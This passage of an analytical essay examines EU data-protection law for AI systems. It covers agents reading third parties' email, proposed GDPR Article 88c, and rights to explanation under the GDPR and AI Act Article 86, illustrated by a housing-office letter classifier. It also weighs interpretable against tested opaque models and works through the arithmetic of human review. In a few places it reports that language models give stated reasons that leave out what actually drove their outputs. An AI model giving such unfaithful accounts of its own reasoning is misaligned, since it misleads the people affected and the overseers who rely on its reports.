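The commission was particularly concerned about people who write to someone who uses an agent. If Anna lets an agent read her inbox, it also reads what her brother Ben wrote about his divorce. Ben has no contract with the company, probably doesn't know about the agent and had no chance to refuse. His position is much weaker than that of the electricity supplier's customers on the tests of expectation and direct link.

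The statement covers only training. It does not address when an agent may lawfully read Ben's message to help Anna answer it, which is the question most users and companies will face. Under the three steps, helping Anna with her email is a specific interest, but access to her whole mailbox is hard to justify as necessary if the agent needs only one conversation. The August draft of the Council of Europe's guidelines, as PPC Land quotes it, warns against "open-ended access to entire mailboxes". The balance depends partly on how often the agent passes Ben's news to someone else. A company would need test results for its own product that count leaks about third parties separately from leaks about users.

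### Should the law name AI?

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR, as part of a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The article would state that a controller may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, where appropriate. The European Parliament and the EU's member states can amend or remove the article, which has no legal force unless they adopt it.

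In the Commission's version, people's interests could still override the controller's, and any law that explicitly requires consent would still apply. Controllers would have to limit the data they use, protect against the disclosure of personal data that remains in a model, and tell people more about the processing. People would also get an unconditional right to object. At present, someone who objects to processing based on legitimate interest has to give reasons based on their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it shows compelling grounds. The article would strengthen people's position on this point, because the EDPB currently treats an unconditional opt-out as an optional safeguard.

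Supporters argue that a plain statement in the law would bring legal certainty. National regulators may judge similar systems differently, and a company that plans to operate in 27 countries wants to know beforehand that it can rely on the legal ground for processing personal data. Small firms without specialist lawyers might gain most.

Opponents reply that legitimate interest is already available as a legal ground. The board accepted in 2024 that it can cover both developing and deploying AI, and has since applied the same three conditions to collecting training data from the web. The article is unnecessary if it only repeats this, and may favour AI over other technology if it does more. Using the supplier's list of keywords would have to pass the ordinary test, while using a language model to read the same emails could be justified under an article written for AI, although the model's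 behaviour is much harder to predict.

The Commission's wording supports the first reading better, because it keeps the balancing test. Regulators and courts might still read the mention of AI as a sign that lawmakers generally accept such processing, and demand less proof. Under the article, the supplier would know that it may rely on legitimate interest, but it would still face the hardest part, which is showing that it needs the model and that the harm from missed emails doesn't outweigh the benefit.

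## What explanation is owed to a person affected, and can test results replace it?

A tenant writes to a council's housing office in an EU country: "Heating packed in Tuesday. I'm 71 and have a bad chest." A language model marks the letter as not urgent, and she waits three weeks in January for a repair. The office may have had a sound legal ground for using the model, and the model may have done well in tests. She still wants to know why this happened to her, and in some circumstances EU law entitles her to an explanation.

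### When the GDPR requires an explanation

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about its likely consequences.

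The tenant's claim therefore depends on whether the label affected her significantly and whether the decision was solely automated. If the label delayed her repair by two hours, the effect was too small, but three weeks without heating is probably significant enough for someone with a bad chest. It is harder to say whether the decision was solely automated, because a member of staff did eventually read her letter and book the repair.

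The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar difficulty in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in Case C-634/21, usually known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the law firm TLT, the bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. The Court also reasoned that a different ruling would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation and the bank would not have the information to give one.

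*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the Court read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

The reasoning seems to apply to the housing office too, although the Court was ruling on a probability, not a label. If staff leave every "not urgent" letter for three weeks, the label has determined the outcome before anyone reads the letter. An employee clicking "confirm" on each label wouldn't change that. The Court set no figure for how closely people must follow a score before they draw strongly on it, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. Staff may agree with 98 per cent of labels because they never check them, or because 98 per cent are right.

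Article 22 may change. In a package proposed in November 2025, the European Commission sought to reword it to state when automated decisions are allowed, including some that a person could have made instead. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their position in October, and White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions no change to the article. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027. Until Parliament and the member states agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

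### What counts as meaningful information

The law firm Arthur Cox points out that SCHUFA settled who owes an explanation but not what it must contain. The Court addressed the required content in February 2025, in Case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and she asked how that company had reached its assessment. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

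According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that makes an automated decision about a person has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, and the Court thought a complex formula would be of no use to the person. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it can't just refuse to give one. It has to submit the material to a court or regulator, which reviews it, in private if necessary, and decides how much the person may see.

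The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, so a convincing story about the decision isn't enough. To let someone challenge a decision, an explanation must also include something they can dispute, such as a wrong date of birth or a rule that shouldn't apply to them.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Philosophers and computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

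### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page, an organisation that uses an AI system to make a decision about someone must, on request, give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A model that decides who qualifies for housing assistance would probably be covered, but one that only puts repair letters in order might not be.

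Article 86 is broader than Article 22 in one way. It omits the word "solely", so a person can have a right to an explanation even when a human made the final decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, confirms. That regulation amended the Act in July and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 86. The postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, which for Annex III start only on 2 December 2027. An organisation could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, so nobody can use the right.

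Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For at least the next year, the tenant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

### Explaining one letter

Suppose the office prompts the model to explain why it marked her letter as not urgent, and the model generates the reason that the letter reports a loss of comfort and no immediate danger. She could easily understand this reason and dispute it by citing her chest problem. But it may not be what decided the label, since models' explanations often leave out factors that influenced their answers. If the office sends her this reason without checking it, the office can't claim to have described the principles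 it actually applied.

The office could instead have an employee read the letter, consider the model's reason and adopt it. The reason would then be the employee's own justification, which they could be asked to defend. This is better for the tenant, but it explains the employee's decision in February, not the model's in January.

An attribution might give her scores of −0.08 for "packed" and +0.05 for "chest". She couldn't do much with these, because they don't refer to any rule and the methods that produce them don't reliably show which way the label would move if a word changed. Attributions work much better for a simple points system. For example, if a credit score is the sum of fixed points and the pass mark is 500, an applicant who has 480 after losing 30 for a late payment would have passed with 510 without it. The attribution gives the exact contribution of the late payment and also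 supplies the counterfactual.

### Why a counterfactual can fail

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). If x is the person's data and f(x) the result, the method looks for the altered data x′ that are closest to x and give the result the person wanted:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = desired result

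Here d measures the size of the change. For a loan, the answer might be that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have been enough. Finding this out doesn't require looking inside the model.

The method suits data that come as a short list of facts. With a letter, the smallest change that reverses the label could be a comma, and nobody would accept "you should have used a comma" as a reason for three weeks without heating. The office therefore has to limit the search to changes in the facts. Suppose it finds that the model would usually have marked the letter urgent if the tenant had been 78. Before telling her so, it tries three rewordings that report the same facts, and runs every version 100 times at each age:

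| Wording | Marked urgent, age 71 | Marked urgent, age 78 |
|---|---|---|
| "Heating packed in Tuesday. I'm 71 and have a bad chest." | 12% | 81% |
| "The heating stopped working on Tuesday. I am 71 and have a bad chest." | 74% | 79% |
| "I'm 71 with a bad chest and the heating packed in Tuesday." | 20% | 31% |
| "My heating broke down on Tuesday. I have a bad chest and I am 71." | 66% | 70% |

The statement about her age is true of the letter she sent. With her wording, the extra seven years raise the chance of an urgent label by 69 percentage points. Averaged over the four wordings, they raise it by only about 22 points, and in the second row the difference is small enough to be random variation. Changing "packed in" to "stopped working" raises the chance by 62 points without changing the facts.

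If the office gave her only the counterfactual about age, she would reasonably conclude that it had an age limit between 71 and 78. She might then challenge that limit as unfair, when no such limit exists and her real grievance is that the model treated plain, informal English as less urgent.

A claim that a different fact would have changed the result is reliable only if it holds when the letter is reworded. If the letter had been classified as urgent in fewer than 10 per cent of runs at age 71 and more than 90 per cent at age 78, whatever the wording, the office could fairly say that age made the difference. The office therefore has to test changes to the facts and changes to the wording separately. It should also report the result as a probability, because a single run at age 78 would still have had a 19 per cent chance of leaving her in the slow queue.

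Here the accurate explanation is that the label depended heavily on how she phrased her letter. The letter is about her, so its wording is arguably part of the personal data whose variation the Court had in mind. That explanation would be embarrassing for an office to write, but it would give her a very strong ground for complaint.

Even a counterfactual that still holds after rewording is only one of many. The model might also have marked the letter urgent if she had mentioned a grandchild staying with her, or a doctor's note. Each of these statements can be true, and the office chooses which one to tell her, so it could easily pick the one that makes its system look most sensible.

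### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If explanations of opaque models are this fragile, one response is to stop using such models for important decisions, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She calls a model interpretable if people can follow how it actually works, as they can with a points system or a short list of rules.

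Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model afterwards because the explanation is a second, simpler model that must be wrong in some cases. If it were always right, it could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one person in ten.

Rudin also denies that an interpretable model usually has to be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts use to forecast whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules, using only age, sex and the number of previous offences, was about as accurate. Anyone can check such a list for mistakes. COMPAS uses far more information, and a typing error in a form can change a defendant's score without the defendant finding out. She proposes barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs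 equally well.

### London's case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argues instead, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), that evidence that a treatment works can justify using it even when nobody can explain how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and how lithium steadies people's moods is still uncertain. Medicine has also had plenty of convincing theories that led doctors to give useless or harmful treatments, so being able to explain a treatment has been a poor guide to whether it helps. On this view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate system because nobody can explain it may be choosing worse care for its patients.

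London and Rudin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. London's argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque model when a simple one does equally well. The choice is harder when the opaque model is clearly better, as it often is at reading free text. A list of keywords is perfectly interpretable, but it will miss the tenant who writes that she can see her breath in the bedroom.

Rudin's side can reasonably answer the appeal to accuracy by pointing out that a test can measure the wrong thing. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model, made of readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients in the data had died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A test on past records would have counted this rule as correct, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients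 home could have killed some of them. Caruana and colleagues retell the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and stress that people found the fault only because they could read the rules. A neural network trained on the same records had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it.

A defender of London can reply that the fault lay in the test. The records showed which patients died under the care they had received, but the hospital wanted to know who could safely go home. A trial of the system in that use would have exposed the problem. The reply is fair, but it sets a much higher standard of proof than a good score on old cases. It also weakens the comparison with drugs. An aspirin tablet is the same from one year to the next, whereas a provider can replace a language model without telling its customers. A doctor also usually sees whether a patient gets better,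 but a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

For text, the office could also combine a language model with a written rule. The model would only fill in a form (heating off: yes; age: 71; illness: yes), and the rule would decide which combinations are urgent. If the model misses the illness, the office can tell the tenant, "We recorded no illness," and she can correct that in one sentence. Her wording may still affect how the model fills in the form, but the mistake would be a factual error that she can see. A fixed rule will handle an unforeseen emergency badly, so the office would need to test whether the combined system catches as many urgent letters as the model does alone.

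### Are people any easier to explain?

Defenders of opaque models often point out that human decision-makers are opaque too. Nobody can trace a housing officer's judgement through the officer's brain, and people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality, and none of them mentioned the position. Qwen3-8B did much the same with the television show at the top of its list.

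It would be unreasonable to demand more self-knowledge from a model than from a person. But a person who gives a reason makes a commitment as well as reporting a cause. If an officer tells a tenant that a broken boiler isn't urgent unless there is a medical risk, the tenant can reply that she has one, her neighbour can expect the same treatment, and a manager can hold the officer to that rule next week. A model's stated reason creates no such commitment, because the next run may give a different label and a different reason.

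Officers do break their commitments, and an office that has never measured its staff's consistency shouldn't assume that they are better than a model. It can test this by giving both the same reworded letters. The stronger point is that the council has to answer for the decision whether an officer or a model made it, and it can adopt a rule, publish it and keep to it even if neither can explain exactly how the decision was made.

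### Justifying a system and justifying a decision

The council has to justify both using the system at all and what happened to this tenant, and much of the dispute comes from treating these as one question. Test results are the right kind of evidence for whether to use the system. If the model catches 97 per cent of urgent letters and the old procedure caught 90 per cent, tenants as a group are better off, and London's argument applies in full.

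She learns very little from the same figure. Suppose the office receives 5,000 urgent letters a year, so the model misses 150, and it marks 44,000 letters as not urgent. The chance that any one of those labels is wrong is about 1 in 290. But suppose 200 of the 44,000 letters came from people with an illness who had no heating in winter, and 60 of those labels were wrong. If we count her as one of that group, the chance that her label is wrong is 3 in 10. Both figures are correct, but which one is relevant depends on the facts of her case, and she can't argue about those unless she knows which facts the system used.

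For this reason, reliability can't replace the explanation that the GDPR requires. Neither Article 15 nor Article 22 has an exception for accurate systems, and a person needs more than an error rate to challenge a decision. Reliability can reduce how often people need an explanation, and test results broken down by group can support a challenge. The tenant would have a much better case if she could see that the model had been wrong for 30 per cent of people in her position.

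### What human review adds

When the GDPR permits an automated decision on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to have a human intervene, to state their view and to contest the decision. Organisations also promise human review as a general safeguard. Whether the review reduces mistakes depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones.

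Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, d the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right decisions that the reviewer mistakenly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Errors left |
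|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Corrects 60%, overturns 2% | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Corrects 30%, overturns 2% | 15 | 19 | 54 |

The last reviewer makes matters worse. A better system also needs a better reviewer. If it made only 10 errors in 1,000, the reviewer in the middle row would correct 6 of them and create about 20 new ones. (This counts all errors as equally bad. For the housing office an unnecessary visit costs much less than a missed emergency, so it can accept more wrongly overturned labels.)

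Review works far better on decisions that people have contested, because a larger share of them are wrong. If 30 of 100 contested decisions are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 18 and overturns one or two correct ones, which leaves about 13 errors. But people contest a decision only if they know about it and have some idea of what went wrong. A good explanation therefore improves human review by helping people contest the decisions that are wrong.

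A reviewer needs the right information as much as skill. A housing officer who reads the tenant's letter can notice that the model overlooked her illness, and one who phones her can learn that her bedroom is at 9°C. An officer who sees only the label and the model's fluent reason for it has little chance of finding a mistake. With loans, even a careful reviewer may be no better than the model at predicting who will repay. Review is still worthwhile because it can correct false information about applicants and give them a hearing, but the bank shouldn't count it as a check on the forecast.

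An office can measure d and f instead of assuming them. It could slip 100 deliberately mislabelled letters into the reviewers' normal work, along with letters it knows are labelled correctly, and count how many labels of each kind they change. If the reviewers correct only five of the 100, they are approving almost everything, and the council would struggle to argue that a person had made the decision about the tenant's heating.
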